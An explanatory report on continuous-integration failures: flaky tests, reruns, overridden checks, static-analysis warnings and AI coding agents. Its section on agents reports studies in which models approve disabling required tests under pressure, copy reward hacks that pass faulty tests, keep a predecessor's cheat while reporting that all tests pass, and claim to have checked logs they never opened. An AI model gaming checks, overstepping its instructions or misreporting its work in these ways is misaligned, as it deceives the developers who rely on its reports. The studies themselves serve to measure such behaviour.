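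Random and repeatable failures need different remedies. Rerunning a test after a network fault may give a more accurate result, but the lasting fix is to remove the test's dependence on the network or on timing. If the main branch is broken or a library is incompatible, a rerun will fail again. The developer should instead run the same check on the main branch without the change. If it fails there too, someone has to repair the branch or the library, and the author of the blocked change may not be the right person to do it. Error messages can also help developers recognize unrelated failures. Huang and colleagues found that similarity to other recent failures was among the best signs that a failure was unrelated to the change.

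An agent evaluation can also have a fault that repeats on every run. The grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected more digits would have rejected it every time. A team that treats every suspicious failure as flaky would keep rerunning such a test instead of correcting the grader.

### Flaky tests also find real bugs

A flaky test can fail because of a real fault, so a team that ignores all flaky tests to protect developers' trust in the rest may miss defects. Sometimes the test is flaky because the product itself is unreliable. A practitioner told Habchi and colleagues about a "flaky test" that turned out to be a memory fault, which the team discovered only when it appeared at a customer's site. The refund agent that asks for consent in three conversations out of four is a similar case, because the defect is that it behaves inconsistently.

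The most detailed evidence comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Its CI system reruns a failed test up to five times and blocks only if every attempt fails. In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) analysed 10,000 consecutive builds from 2022. Every build contained at least one flaky test. In 2,415 builds, at least one test failed on every attempt, which the researchers took as a sign of a real fault. In 1,766 of those builds, or 73 percent, all the tests that failed on every attempt had been flaky in other builds. If Chromium had ignored every test with a record of flakiness, those 1,766 builds would have appeared free of faults.

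This probably overstates the number of real faults, because a flaky test can fail six times in a row. Ge and Zhang examined 50 jobs that had kept failing through ten automatic reruns and found that four were flaky. But an error of that size would not change most of the Chromium result.

Haben and colleagues also tested whether software could tell flaky failures from genuine ones. They trained a model on the words in each test's code, a method that had worked well in earlier research. Its precision in identifying flaky failures was 99.2 percent, but it mislabelled 76.2 percent of genuine failures as flaky. Precision could be high despite these errors because flaky failures outnumbered genuine ones by about 94 to one, so labelling every failure flaky would have given 98.9 percent precision. Training the model on individual failures led it to miss fewer faults but produce many more false alarms.

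| What the model learned from | Genuine failures dismissed | Genuine share of the failures it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Flaky and non-flaky tests | 76% | about 18% |
| Individual failures | 20% | about 9% |
| Individual failures, plus run time and past flakiness | 42% | about 32% |

The last column is calculated from the error rates that Haben and colleagues report. No version of the model would have given Chromium's developers a list of failures they could trust, and the version that missed the fewest faults would have sent them about ten false alarms for each genuine failure. Most of the missed failures behind the 76 percent figure came from tests with no recorded flakiness, which the model had misjudged. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) instead presents the figure as the share of faults Chromium would have missed by ignoring all failures of flaky tests.

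The same paper reports evidence from Firefox, where Rahman and Rigby found a dramatic increase in user crash reports when developers had ignored flaky test failures. This is an association, and a team that ships despite failed tests may also be hurrying in other ways that cause crashes. But few other results connect ignored failures to harm outside the development team.

Haben and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Apple, where engineers scored tests by how erratically they behaved and reduced flakiness by 44 percent while losing less than 1 percent of fault detection. The Apple team used the scores to find and rank the worst tests, which is much more selective than ignoring every test that has ever been flaky. It is sensible to judge the particular failure as well as the test's record. For example, a test that usually fails with a timeout deserves a closer look when it fails with a wrong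 refund amount.

Rerunning a failed check does not reliably show whether the failure is flaky. *230,439 Test Failures Later* cites a study in which the rerun feature of Maven, a tool for building Java programs, identified only 23 percent of flaky failures. Many of the rest would have looked like genuine faults. Ge and Zhang found that about 29 percent of their flaky builds needed more than one rerun before the result changed, and a few needed 20.

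### How far automatic repair has come

Repairing flaky tests spares developers the choice between ignoring failures and investigating every one. This is often slow because the developer must first reproduce the failure. Language models can now do part of the work. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Uber ran on its flaky tests for six months.

FlakyGuard first runs a test up to 1,000 times to reproduce the failure, and records which functions the program calls. A language model then follows the calls that seem relevant, proposes a cause and edits the test. If the edited test passes another 1,000 runs, the system sends the fix to a developer for review. The results narrowed at each stage:

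| Stage | Tests |
|---|---|
| Repair attempted | 1,115 |
| Failure reproduced | 798 |
| Fix produced | 380 |
| Fix accepted by developers | 197 |

Developers accepted a fix for about 18 percent of the tests that the system attempted. The system used OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. Newer models would probably be better at diagnosing causes and writing fixes, but they would not necessarily help with the 317 tests whose failure never recurred. Some rejections had little to do with the quality of the fix, because a developer had already fixed the test by hand.

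Other fixes weakened the test to make it pass. In one example, a test failed at random because it sometimes finished before the program had made an expected call. A proper fix makes the test wait for the call. An easier fix marks the call as optional, which stops the random failures but also lets the test pass when the program never makes the call. Uber's developers said they did not want such fixes. Because a weakened test can pass 1,000 runs in a row, FlakyGuard's own validation cannot detect the problem, and a developer has to check what each repaired test still requires.

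## What developers do after a check fails

Weakening a test is one of several ways to get past a failed check. Suppose the refund agent's evaluation fails because the agent paid a customer without asking first. The table lists what the shop's developer could do next, roughly in order of how much protection each option leaves in place.

| Response | In the refund example | What it leaves on record |
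|---|---|---|
| Fix the cause | Restore the missing line in the prompt | A new commit, with a failed run before it and a passing run after it |
| Investigate | Read the transcript before choosing a response | Nothing, unless the developer writes a comment |
| Rerun | Run the same scenarios again | A new result, which may hide the old one |
| Override | Merge although the consent check has failed | A merged change with a failed check |
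| Narrow the check | Remove the consent scenario or lower the threshold | A commit, if the team stores its evaluation with its code |
| Disable the check | Stop the evaluation from running, or make it advisory | Often just a changed setting |
| Release by another route | Edit the live prompt without a pull request | No test result at all |

Fixing the problem, investigating the failure and rerunning the check all leave the check in force. Overriding the check lets one change through, while narrowing or disabling it also affects later changes by people who never saw the failure. Releasing the agent by another route bypasses every check on the normal path. These responses run only roughly from least to most harmful, because overriding a broken grader can do less harm than rerunning a working one until the agent passes.

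When someone reruns a failed run on GitHub, the default data contain only the latest attempt, so a run that passes the second time appears never to have failed. Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues had to retrieve 204,106 earlier attempts separately to study failures on GitHub in *Stuck on Red?* (2026). A team that counts failures from the default data will underestimate how often its checks fail.

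A disabled check can be hard to spot because its configuration file may stay in the project. In *Beyond the YAML File*, Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman (2026) found a project with 13 configured workflows (sets of automated steps, such as running tests), only two of which had any recorded runs. Overrides are easier to count because the failed result stays with the merged change.

### How long failures last

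Khatami and colleagues picked 21 GitHub projects that differed in popularity, activity and failure rate, and read their run records, commits and discussions. Four had no failures. Of the other 17 projects, 13 fixed failures within a day, six left failures on the main branch for longer before fixing them, and four ignored failures or abandoned the check. The groups overlap because some projects responded in more than one way, so the counts don't measure how often developers chose each response.

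One maintainer merged a change, commenting that the failures were expected and a fix would follow soon. The fix came in a later pull request. In another project, a reviewer approved a change despite a failure on one operating system, calling the failure "unrelated". The same reviewer was happy to remove a coverage check whose results they hadn't looked at in years. A third project disabled two workflows that kept failing. Most of these look like considered decisions, though nobody had to show that the failure was unrelated or that the fix would come.

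Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues measured failures on a much larger scale, using almost 31 million runs between February and September 2026. They looked only at projects' main branches, so their results concern what teams tolerate after a merge. About two thirds of failures ended by the next run. One in five lasted more than a day, and these accounted for 92 percent of the time workflows spent failing.

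In 41.8 percent of cases, the workflow passed again without any change to the project. Only about 7 of those 41.8 percentage points come from runs that started when someone pushed new code, where a rerun nearly always ended the failure. Most of the rest come from other runs, such as scheduled ones, which may have passed the next time without anyone doing anything, so the 41.8 percent doesn't show how often developers reran a failed workflow until it passed. In a sample of 100 failures, those that ended without a change were most often due to network trouble or an outside service.

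Development usually continued during longer failures. In 63 percent of cases where a workflow failed at least twice in a row, developers committed new changes before it recovered. Among scheduled workflows that failed for more than a week, the figure was 74 percent. These projects were active, but their developers may not have known about the failure. GitHub notifies only the person who last changed the workflow's schedule, and only if that person has asked for such messages. A nightly agent evaluation on GitHub could also fail for weeks without its developers knowing.

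When new code ended a failure, the change included the failing workflow's own file in 9.2 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent in ordinary development. Some of these edits will have repaired a broken workflow, and others will have made its checks less strict. The study doesn't separate the two, and a passing result doesn't show which occurred.

### Reruns at OpenStack

OpenStack developers request a rerun by commenting "recheck" on a change, and the comment stays in the change's discussion. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (Maipradit, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used these comments to study 66,932 reviews from four of OpenStack's most active projects between August 2012 and June 2022.

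A build failed in 41,868 of the reviews, and someone requested at least one rerun after a failure in 55 percent of those (23,086). But a review usually contains several versions of the change, which OpenStack calls patch sets, and developers reran builds for only 26 percent of the patch sets that had failed. For the rest, they presumably uploaded a new version or gave up.

Maipradit and colleagues then followed the 36,783 patch sets that developers had rerun:

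| Result | Patch sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed after one rerun | 8,965 | 24% |
| Passed after several reruns | 6,517 | 18% |
| Still failing after one rerun | 12,063 | 33% |
| Still failing after several reruns | 9,238 | 25% |

Altogether, 42 percent went from failing to passing. When the first rerun failed, developers tried again in 57 percent of cases, and 41 percent of those patch sets eventually passed, which may explain why people keep trying. Some of the failures that cleared on a rerun may still have been caused by real but intermittent bugs.

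The reruns used 187.4 years of computing time, counting parallel machines separately. Maipradit and colleagues classify only 16.8 of those years as justifiable, meaning that a single rerun changed the result. Because this standard depends on the outcome, a developer who reads the log, correctly blames the network and then hits another network fault has made an unjustifiable rerun. A lucky rerun counts as justifiable even if the developer never looked at the log. The remaining 170.6 years are therefore a poor measure of carelessness, though they are a fair estimate of the computing time a more reliable test system could have saved. At a commercial provider's prices, those years would have cost about $1.1 million over the decade.

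Reruns were also associated with long delays. The median patch set without a rerun took just under three hours to review. The median was 41 hours when one rerun changed the result, and about 100 hours when it took several. This comparison exaggerates the effect of rerunning, because many patch sets without a rerun had passed the first time and needed no diagnosis. *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020) found that pull requests with restarted builds took about three times as long to merge, but that comparison is open to a similar objection.

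OpenStack's testing guide tells developers not to rerun a build just to see whether it fails again: "please DO NOT DO THAT". It allows reruns only after developers have read the logs, tried to reproduce the failure and reported a bug, which they should cite in the rerun request. The recheck command did not enforce these rules.

Maipradit and colleagues invited 936 developers who had used the command to take a survey, and 24 gave valid answers. Only five hadn't known about the guidelines, yet 14 said they reran at least half of their failures, so ignorance of the guidelines does not seem to be the main problem. All 24 thought reading the logs was practical, and 20 thought the same of reproducing a failure locally where possible. They were much less convinced by bug reports. "Issuing the bug doesn't guarantee any feedback from the team," one wrote. Only six reported any oversight of reruns.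 With so few replies, the percentages mean little, but it is plausible that developers chose reruns because following the guidelines could take hours and produce no response, while a rerun only required typing one word.

Some developers requested reruns even when nothing was blocking them. About 3 percent of patch sets whose builds had all passed still received a recheck request, and more than half of these included a failed advisory test. Developers can evidently react to a failed test even when it can't block a merge.

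Reruns look much rarer in studies that count every build. Developers reran about 1.1 percent of the builds that Ge and Zhang collected, excluding those waiting for a maintainer's approval. In the Travis CI study, the share was at least 1.72 percent. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 26 percent at OpenStack, which is a share of failed patch sets only. If one build in ten fails, as on the main branches that Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues studied, 1.1 percent of all builds is roughly one rerun for every nine failures. That is still well below OpenStack's rate, so a team should measure its own rate before assuming that its developers behave like OpenStack's.

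### Merging without a passing result

Zampetti, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on the Interplay between Pull Request Review and Continuous Integration*, analysed 64,865 pull request discussions in 69 open-source projects and read 857 of them closely. Pull requests with passing builds were more likely to be merged, but other features of the review process mattered more. In many discussions, developers were struggling to configure the CI system itself. The 13 developers who answered a survey said they would merge despite a failure in some cases, such as when someone had opened another pull request to fix it, or when the only problem was a minor warning about code style or structure.

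Coverage checks give a clearer view of the reasons. Sterk, Wessel and colleagues (2024), in *Running a Red Light*, surveyed people whose projects used Codecov, a tool that can fail a pull request if it leaves too little of the code tested. Of the 2,000 people they invited, 278 completed the survey, and more than 80 percent said they ignored failed coverage checks at least sometimes. Asked when they would do so, they most often gave these reasons in their own words:

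| Reason | Contributors | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Something else is more important | 27% | 20% |
| The change in coverage is trivial | 24% | 28% |
| The code is hard to test | 24% | 22% |
| The failure has nothing to do with the change | 21% | 24% |
| Someone will add tests later | 16% | 14% |
| Better coverage isn't worth the effort | 12% | 6% |

Developers who say the coverage change is trivial or the failure is unrelated are describing a false block. Those who say they have something more important to do, or promise to add tests later, accept that the check is right but merge anyway. A better check would help with false blocks, but it wouldn't stop developers from merging because of a deadline.

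The 80 percent figure is a poor guide to how teams will treat agent evaluations. Someone who has ignored a single coverage check can answer "sometimes", and the survey doesn't separate blocking checks from advisory ones, so it's unclear how many of these decisions were overrides. Low coverage means only that some of the code is untested, whereas a failed consent check comes with a transcript of the agent paying out without asking. The coverage check was still useful despite the ignored failures, since the same respondents ranked the failed status check as by far the strongest incentive to improve coverage.

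Developers sometimes have good reason not to run a check at all. In *Which Commits Can Be CI Skipped?*, Abdalkareem, Mujahid and colleagues (2018) examined 1,813 commits for which developers had told Travis CI not to run. Just over half changed documentation or other files without source code. Another 15 percent only prepared a new version number, and 6 percent changed code comments. But 10.5 percent changed source code, 6 percent changed the build configuration, and 1 percent changed tests. At most about one in six skipped commits therefore changed something that a build might usefully have tested.

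Skipping was also rare. Only 58 of the 392 Java projects had ever done it, and on average they skipped 3 percent of their commits. Abdalkareem and colleagues estimated that simple rules could have safely skipped about 18 percent of builds across all 392 projects. Open-source developers seem to have run unnecessary checks far more often than they skipped necessary ones.

Those rules could be dangerous for an agent team because they treat changes to text files as harmless, and an agent's prompt may well be in a text file. Under such a rule, the shop's shortened prompt would not have triggered an evaluation, and GitHub counts a skipped check as passed.

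### Who waits for the checks on agent-written code

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied 6,819 accepted pull requests written with four coding agents: Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. The pull requests came from fairly popular open-source projects and date from no later than August 2025. The researchers scored developers by how much of a project's earlier work they had written or reviewed, and called the top fifth core developers and the rest peripheral. Their analysis of checks covers only the 6,337 pull requests merged by the same person who had given the agent its task.

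| State of the checks at the merge | Peripheral developers (5,319) | Core developers (1,018) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Failed | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| No checks ran | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| Not accounted for | 17.8% | 21.1% |

The last row is the remainder after adding up the study's figures. The study does not explain it, and it is large enough to change the conclusion. Cynthia and colleagues say they count a pull request as failed unless every check succeeded, so the missing cases may be ones in which someone cancelled a check or the system skipped it. If all of them belonged with the failures, the two groups would be equal, at about 38 percent. The difference in merges without any checks depends less on the missing cases. If all of them belonged there instead, peripheral developers would still have the higher share (37 to 32 percent).

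In one example, a peripheral developer asked Copilot to move a set of interface tests to a new format. The checks failed. Copilot reported that it had fixed the problem and that all tests now passed, but the checks failed again. After more attempts, the main build passed, and the developer accepted the work with two other checks still failing. It isn't clear whether the developer had looked into those two failures or had run out of patience.

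Cynthia and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may have had nothing to do with the change. The share could be large, since Huang and colleagues judged more than 40 percent of build failures in the Apache projects they studied to be unrelated to the change. A typical pull request had eight or nine checks, and a single failure put it in the failed group. A merge without checks may only mean that the project had none for that type of change. The figures therefore show that many people merge agent-written code without a clean result, but not how many of them took a risk by doing it.

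The study also doesn't compare agents' code with human-written code, so it can't show that developers are more relaxed about agents' work. It covers only people who merged work they had assigned, so it leaves out merges by colleagues with less interest in finishing the task.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agent-written pull requests were less likely to be merged the more checks they failed. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15 percent lower odds of a merge. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance of a merge falls by less than 15 percent. For example, a pull request with a 70 percent chance of being merged would have a 66 percent chance after one more failed check.

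Studies of rejected work differ on how often a failed check was the reason. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 306 bug fixes by agents that developers had closed without merging, and attributed 21 of the rejections (6.9 percent) to failed CI. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 326 such fixes, and attributed 18.1 percent of the rejections to failed tests and 2.1 percent to failed builds. Much of the gap probably comes from 151 cases in which Abujadallah and colleagues found no clear reason. Excluding those cases raises their figure to 13.5 percent. In both studies, developers closed most of the fixes for another reason or for no identifiable reason. Many had gone without activity for too long.

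Another worry is that coding agents will delete or rewrite the tests that their code fails. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 6,582 pull requests with signs of agent involvement and 3,122 without. Those with agent involvement more often added tests, while human-written ones more often modified or deleted existing tests. This is mildly reassuring, although an agent could add many tests and still weaken the one that matters. People also have ordinary reasons to delete tests, such as removing a feature.

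### When an AI agent has to respond

An AI agent that writes or reviews code can respond to a failed check in most of the ways a person can. Researchers studying agents can build a faulty check themselves, so they know which response was right. They can seldom tell this from records of human developers.

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in small teams where a scripted colleague created a problem. Leading models passed at least 93 percent of the tests in which the colleague pressed for an unsafe shortcut. In one of the failures, Claude Opus 5.5 was responsible for the answer checker of a daily puzzle app, and nobody could change the app's tests without the model's approval. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it, and a colleague wanted to release that night.

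The model detected the error and proposed correcting the expected answer. It refused to disable the test, because that would have switched off the other checks in it. The colleague then prepared a change that removed only the faulty check and left a note to return to it. The model approved the change, and the colleague merged it. Wu and colleagues score this as a failure because the model's instructions forbade any change to the tests, though no player would have received a wrong result. Many human maintainers would also have approved the change, but the model had no authority to make an exception, and its first suggestion would have kept a working check in place.

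In a separate task, the check protected people with a sesame allergy, and the same model refused every time to approve a change that would have let unlabelled products through. It appears to have weighed the likely harm in each case instead of applying the rule as written. This works well as long as the model judges the harm correctly, but teams often set a rule because they don't want to depend on that judgement just before a release.

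Group pressure made some models more likely to approve. In a similar software task, Opus 5.5 approved disabling a required test in 22 percent of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43 to 48 percent when four or more teammates backed the request. With fifteen neutral teammates, it approved in 8 percent of runs, so the increase came from teammates' support, not the size of the team. Claude Fable 5.1 never approved when one teammate asked, but approved in 11 percent of runs when sixteen teammates were in favour. Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon never approved.

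Vaid (2026) examined what agents do when they see others cheat in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test. Honest agents could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Cheating meant writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

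Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammates' work. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. This led many agents to aim for a pass instead of a correct answer. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

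When the team's shared record showed a cheat that the tests had accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too. Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected by the reviewer. Agents can still learn from a rejected attempt how to pass the test, which is a reason to be careful about what a shared record contains.

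Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the tests had accepted a cheat. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut this to 12, and two such warnings cut it to 2. In another experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record already showed an accepted cheat, compared with 20 percent if the cheat had no label. Admitting in the record that the test was faulty also reduced copying, from 86 to 44 percent for GPT-4.1 but only from 95 to 81 percent for Luna.

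Cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the corresponding rates were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next one.

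In all these experiments, the faulty test rejected every correct solution, so an honest agent had no way to pass. The results therefore don't show what agents do when a check finds a real fault that they could fix. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. In Wu and colleagues' study, however, Opus 5.5 approved disabling a required test, which suggests that a model's conduct with its own code poorly predicts how it will handle a colleague's request.

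A cheat can also remain in the code after another agent takes over. Wu and colleagues had models take over coding sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on the tests. Leading models failed 56 of 165 such takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. In one case, Opus 5.5 recognised that a test was wrong, kept the line that the earlier model had added to satisfy it, and reported that all tests passed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra removed the line and left the faulty test failing. In a similar task where the earlier model had edited the test itself, Astra left the edit in place and Opus reversed it.

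Showing the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed reduced the number of runs in which an edited test survived from 17 of 18 to 1. Code written to satisfy a faulty test still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22. Models seem more likely to restore an altered test than to remove code that makes a test pass.

Models also missed misconduct when they had a lot of work to review. Wu and colleagues asked models to check their teammates' test logs. Entries that would have revealed a forbidden change to the tests had been deleted from one log. With up to four teammates, the two Claude models always handled this properly. With sixteen, in 74 percent of runs they checked only some of the logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about every log. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen logs every time. In control runs, the leading models reported the deletion whenever they opened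 the altered log.

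## What made developers act on warnings at Google and Facebook

Developers may ignore even an accurate warning if it reaches them at the wrong time. Facebook and Google both learned this with static analysis tools, which look for faults in code without running it. These tools normally give the same result for the same code, so flakiness is unlikely to explain why developers ignored their warnings.

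### The same analysis at night and during review

Facebook's tool Infer looks for faults that could crash an app, such as code that uses a value that may not exist. In the first trial, Infer ran every night on the whole Android app and listed the issues it found. Its makers reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The makers thought they had got the false-positive rate below 20 percent, but developers acted on almost none of the issues.

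Infer's makers then ran it on each change as the author submitted it for review. The findings appeared as comments on the change, next to those from human colleagues. The comments did not block the change, so developers could ignore them, but they fixed more than 70 percent of the findings. Peter O'Hearn, one of Infer's makers, dates the comparison to 2014 in the slides for *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* and says the analysis was the same both times.

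Facebook's developers gave two explanations. First, a report about old code interrupts their work, and they have to remember how that code works before they can judge the report. During review they already have the change in mind and expect comments on it. Second, the nightly reports were hard to assign to the right person, because whoever introduced the fault may have left the company and the developer who gets the report may never have worked on that code. A comment on a new change goes to the person who just wrote it.

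Infer's design reflected both points. Its makers aimed to return results within 15 to 20 minutes, including the time to build the program, because a comment that arrived after an hour could be too late. By default, Infer reported only problems that the change had introduced. It recognised old problems by their type and by the parts of the error message that don't depend on location, so moving a file didn't make an old problem look new.

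This was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment. The first trial was small, but a 70 percent fix rate would still have meant at least 14 fixes out of 20. A bigger problem is that the two sets of bugs were different. The nightly list covered code that was already in the app, where a fault may have done no visible harm and a fix might break something else. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey in which developers considered 74 percent of the issues that stopped new code from compiling to be real problems, compared with 21 percent of those found in code already checked in. Tests and reviewers have usually caught the serious faults by the time code is checked in, which probably also explains some of the gap at Facebook.

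People act on warnings about old code when that is their job. Facebook's security tool, Zoncolan, regularly scanned the company's whole web codebase, and security engineers worked through the results. Over six months, Facebook fixed 122 severe issues from these scans and 211 that Zoncolan had found in new changes. Zoncolan commented directly on a new change only if the type of warning was very reliable. Less certain warnings went to the security engineer on call, who could block the change.

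### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

Showing developers reasonably accurate warnings during review, as Facebook did, may not be enough to make them act. Google had already tried this with FindBugs, a tool that looks for error-prone patterns in Java programs, and had given up.

In the first attempt, in 2006, FindBugs ran every night and the results went to a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but developers rarely used the dashboard because it was outside their normal work, and the mixture of old and new warnings distracted them.

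Next, a small team checked each night's new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, Google held a week in which hundreds of engineers worked on FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16 percent of those they reviewed. Interruption can't fully explain why they fixed so few, because the week was meant for this work. Sadowski and colleagues conclude that many warnings were about real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

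Google's third attempt showed FindBugs warnings during code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. Google dropped the integration in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Developers had lost trust in the warnings, some of which described old problems as new. They could also hide warnings or filter them by confidence level, so two people looking at the same change might see different results. The attempt shows that presenting warnings during code review is not enough, but there is no published fix rate to show how much worse it did than Infer.

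Google came to judge its tools by effective false positives, which are warnings that lead to no positive action from the developer, whether or not they are technically correct. One check flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer complained that the check had miscounted. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only one type of placeholder and the developers were using others. The complaints stopped when the team explained this in the warning message, which made the check easier to understand but no more accurate.

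### Different standards for blocking and commenting

After FindBugs, Google settled on two places to show warnings. Some checks became compiler errors, which stop the developer immediately because the compiler can't turn the source code into a runnable program until they are fixed. Others became comments in code review. Google stopped using compiler warnings, which don't stop the build, because developers ignored them.

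| | Compiler error | Review comment |
|---|---|---|
| Effective false positives | None | Up to 10% |
| Repair | Easy, if possible with a fix the tool can apply | May need more thought, with guidance from the tool |
| Subject | Correctness only | Anything that could significantly affect code quality |

Before Google turned on a new compiler error, it removed every existing violation. The team adding the error ran the check on the whole codebase and generated a fix for each violation. A tool then split the fixes into small changes, tested them and sent each one to the team that owned the code. Google turned on the error after the owners had approved the changes. Otherwise, a developer editing one line could have had a build fail because of a fault someone else had written years earlier.

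Of the Google developers who received a fix for code they had already checked in, 57 percent were happy, 41 percent were neutral and 2 percent were unhappy. This suggests that people mind receiving a fix much less than being told about a problem, although Google chose these checks partly because the problems they find are easy to fix.

Cleaning up warnings probably takes less work now. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an AI agent that produced plausible fixes for 968 of 1,000 static analysis warnings from 106 Java projects, at an average of four minutes each. At that speed, one copy of the agent could process all 9,473 of Google's FindBugs warnings in about 26 days. But a plausible fix can be wrong, so somebody still has to review it.

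Sadowski chose the 10 percent limit for review comments "somewhat arbitrarily", though it later seemed to suit developers and matched limits at other companies. To enforce it, Google gave reviewers a "Please fix" button and gave both reviewers and authors a "Not useful" button. If a tool's "Not useful" clicks rose above 10 percent of its "Please fix" clicks, the team in charge switched the tool off until its owners had improved it. In early 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times a day. Google puts its overall rate of effective false positives at just below 5 percent, which is close to the ratio of those clicks.

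Click counts leave out developers who didn't respond. *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives* cites earlier Google figures of 93,000 recommendations a day, which drew 716 positive reactions and 48 negative ones, so fewer than one in a hundred got any reaction. Google defines a comment that a developer silently ignores as an effective false positive, so the true rate of effective false positives could be well above 5 percent. But developers will also have fixed many problems without clicking anything. A team that copies the 10 percent limit should check what happened to the code as well as counting complaints.

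Individual settings can also hide faults in the checks. Google once let each developer choose which style warnings to see, and developers hid the bad warnings instead of reporting them. When Google removed the settings, developers complained immediately, and their complaints led the team to real faults, such as a C++ checker that had been running on files in another language. Google now allows such settings only for whole projects, so that everyone on a project sees the same results.

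### What newer tools add

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Facebook's parent company in which language models write tests for risky code changes. Each test passes on the old code and fails on the new code, which may mean that the change has a bug or only that its author meant to change the behaviour. After models and people had filtered the results, the researchers sent chat messages to 41 engineers over about six weeks. Eight of the messages were about real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures.

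About 80 percent of the messages were therefore false alarms, eight times Google's limit for review comments. But engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss one. They saw a description of what had changed, for example that an expression used to be true and was now false, and were asked whether they expected that. They weren't shown a test to debug. Becker and colleagues argue that a team can tolerate about ten times as many false alarms when the question is this simple as when it is about the order of items in a large data structure.

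Each engineer got only one message, so nobody could grow tired of them. The result shows that a single false alarm can be a small burden, but not that developers would put up with four false alarms in every five messages for a year. It also makes the 15-minute target look less strict, because Meta's system ran overnight on the previous day's changes and engineers still answered. A day's delay may be acceptable if the message concerns the engineer's own recent work.

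Semgrep's *Security that Ships*, a 2026 report from a company that sells security scanners, shows a similar pattern. Among the customers with the highest fix rates, teams resolved findings from a pull request in 4.8 days on average, compared with 43 days for similar findings from a later full scan. Semgrep attributes the delay to lost context. However, the author of a pull request also wants to merge it, which creates a natural deadline that findings in released code don't have.

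Fix rates vary widely even among tools that comment during review. According to *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers at the appliance maker Beko acted on 73.8 percent of an AI reviewer's comments, which is close to Infer's rate. *BitsAI-CR* (2025), which describes an AI reviewer at ByteDance, reports 26.7 percent for one programming language, but it measures acceptance differently. Acting on more comments may have delayed pull requests at Beko, where the average time to close one rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the AI reviewer was introduced.

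Relevance may explain some of the variation. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that most AI review tools on GitHub comment on every change, even when nothing is worth raising. Who gets the suggestion also matters. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) reports that open-source projects had accepted 12 of its 57 unsolicited pull requests, with some still awaiting review. It contrasts this with a repair tool at Bloomberg, where engineers accepted about 75 percent of fixes. That tool showed each fix in an open pull request to the people who knew the code best.

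The evidence on ready-made fixes is weaker than Google's experience suggests. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), developers at Meta applied an AI-written fix for 19 percent of the review comments that called for a change, and the rate for a similar system at Google was 15 percent. These figures understate how often developers fixed the problem, because many will have dealt with the comment in their own way. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of research, cites a study of 30 Java projects in which developers fixed more of the warnings that gave them enough context to understand and repair the fault, though those faults may also have been simpler.

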